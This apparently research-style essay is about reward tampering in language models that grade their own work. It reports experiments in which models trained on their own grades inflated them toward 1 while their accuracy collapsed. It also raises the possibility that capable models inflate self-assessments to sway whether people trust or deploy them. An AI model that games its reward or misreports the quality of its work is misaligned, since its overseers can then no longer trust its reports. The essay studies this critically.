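With r = 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.9, manipulation is worth 10, and starting with honest work is worth at most 9.7. Most of this result is already in the assumptions, but the proof shows that the discount factor makes no difference, so an agent that cares more about the future has no more reason to be honest.

A model that is rewarded with its own grade meets these assumptions if its work is imperfect. It produces a text y and a grade g, and receives g as its reward. It can always earn the maximum by giving any text a grade of 1.

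To test whether training would lead real models to wirehead, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The researchers expected wireheading when an agent can influence its measured reward, that influence lasts from round to round, and manipulation keeps earning more reward than honest work. They compared three arrangements.

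| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade minus accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | None, as there is no grade |
| Honest | Yes | External score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

The Selfgrade and Honest arrangements used the same prompts and the same two steps, first the answer and then the grade, but only in Selfgrade did the grade set the reward. In Selfgrade, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. For film reviews, the grade exceeded accuracy by less, about 0.20. In Honest, the grade was close to or below accuracy for both reviews and arithmetic.

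Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks because the model expects a lower reward from honest work. This fits their proof, in which the gain from manipulating is 1 − r, where r is the reward for honest work. The gain is only 0.05 for a model that gets 95% of its sums right, but 0.8 for one whose summaries score 0.2.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as additive rewards. I find that hard to reconcile with the set-up, in which the model's only reward was its grade. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in the training pushed it to lose that ability.

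### How large was the inflation?

The figures for summaries depend heavily on the external score, ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written beforehand. A good summary in different words scores low, and so does a one-sentence summary if the reference has several sentences. Even the control model, which trained directly on this score, reached only about 0.20.

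An honest reader might give 0.7 to a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.2. The excess of 0.55 in the Honest arrangement may therefore partly reflect a difference between the two scales, so it doesn't prove that the models were badly overconfident. Comparing the arrangements is safer because the same scale applies to both. If accuracy in the Honest arrangement was also about 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75, against 0.97 in the Selfgrade arrangement. Higher grades would then account for about 0.22 of the 0.37 difference between the two excesses, and worse summaries for the other 0.15.

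The summaries are worse because, in the Selfgrade arrangement, the text matters only through the grade the model gives it. Once nearly every grade is 1, nothing keeps the summaries good.

Separating the grade from the reward removed the model's incentive to inflate its grades, but gave it no incentive to grade accurately. Shao and colleagues added one by comparing each self-grade with the verifier's.

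The two models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger ones might resist inflation or exploit the grade more subtly. Manipulation was also as easy as possible, because the researchers gave each model control of its reward and it had only to write a high number. The experiment is good evidence that training will lead a model to use such control when it has it. It does not show whether a model would try to gain that control, for instance by editing a file of stored grades.

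Current-reward-function optimisation would not have helped here. Throughout the experiment, the model's reward equalled whatever grade it stated, so a planner that judged every future by that rule would also have written a grade of 1.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

The theory of the delusion box assumes an agent that wants reward. Alexander Turner objected in a 2022 essay that training need not produce such an agent. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the policy by strengthening whatever led to it. A model rewarded for accurate summaries might end up caring about accuracy, or might only acquire a habit of checking names and dates. It need not care about the reward itself, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to seize control of it.

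Turner gives a reason to doubt that wireheading would arise through training. Reward can only strengthen what an agent has done, so if a model never tries to overwrite its stored grades, training can't reinforce that behavior.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of agent. Byrnes's arguments concern agents that plan with a model of the world and favour plans that a learned estimate of reward scores highly. Such an agent can prefer a trick it has never tried, because it can predict the result. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is the extreme case, since its designers built the pursuit of reward into how it chooses.

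The experiment by Africa and Ting involved no such planner. It used a training method called REINFORCE, which, like majority-vote training, compares each reward with an average, but here it is a running average of past rewards. If a model grades its summaries 0.5 half the time and 1 half the time, the average is 0.75, so training strengthens grades of 1 and weakens grades of 0.5. As grades of 1 become more common, the average approaches 1, and training changes little after that. The model's grades rise without it wanting anything or understanding that the grades set its reward.

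This fits Turner's account of how reward works, but it makes that account much less reassuring for developers. The grade became useless whether or not any model aimed at reward. His point about untried actions offered no protection either, because the models already wrote high grades some of the time. It offers more protection where manipulation takes a long and unusual series of steps.

The result can't show that the models had learned to aim for reward, because a habit of writing "1" would produce the same grades. Telling a trained model that low grades now earn the reward could distinguish the two. A model that aimed for reward and believed the message should switch to low grades at once, while one with only a habit should keep writing "1" until further training changed it.

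The distinction matters most outside the training set-up. A habit of writing high grades would probably affect only grades, but an aim of getting reward could lead a model to seek it in other ways. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades do not set the reward, to influence whether people trust or deploy them. A model would need aims and some understanding of its situation to do this, and their experiment provides no evidence for or against the possibility.

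### Self-judgement as a temporary supplement

A less ambitious approach adds the agent's self-grades to an external reward for part of the training. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out long tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. The environment's reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and arrives only at the end of the task. Before each action, the agent labels its progress as positive, neutral or negative and gives a short reason, then reads this judgement when choosing what to do next.

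The labels can also enter the reward, as +0.1, 0 or −0.1 for each step:

R = environment's reward + λ × (sum of the label rewards)

The weight λ was 0 for the first 40 training steps, rose to 1 by step 50, stayed there until step 70 and fell back towards 0 by step 80. Training ended at step 100, so the last 20 steps relied almost entirely on the environment's reward. Wang and colleagues say they reduced λ because the label rewards are a form of reward shaping that is not based on differences in potential, so keeping them could change which policy is best.

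The table shows how often their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, succeeded in the online shop.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Environment's reward only, no self-judgement | 32.0% |
| Self-judgement as guidance, never as reward | 49.2% |
| Also as reward, at full weight from the start | 39.7% |
| Also as reward, on schedule but without the final reduction | 53.2% |
| Also as reward, on the full schedule | 56.3% |

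About 17 of the 24 percentage points gained came from the agent reading its own judgement before acting, and about 7 came from rewarding that judgement. Rewarding the judgement at full weight from the start was worse than not rewarding it at all. In a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the reward added less than one point in the shop but 5.5 points on a set of household tasks.

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate the judgements of a much larger one, then used the resulting judge to guide and reward the agent. The training became unstable, which they attribute to a mismatch between the fixed examples the judge had learned from and the agent's changing behaviour.

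The reward for each label is small, but together these rewards can exceed the reward for success. A household task allows up to 50 steps, so at full weight an agent that wandered until the steps ran out and labelled every one positive would receive 5. An agent that finished in ten steps, also labelling each one positive, would receive 2, including 1 for completing the task. The schedule limits how long training can favour the first agent over the second.
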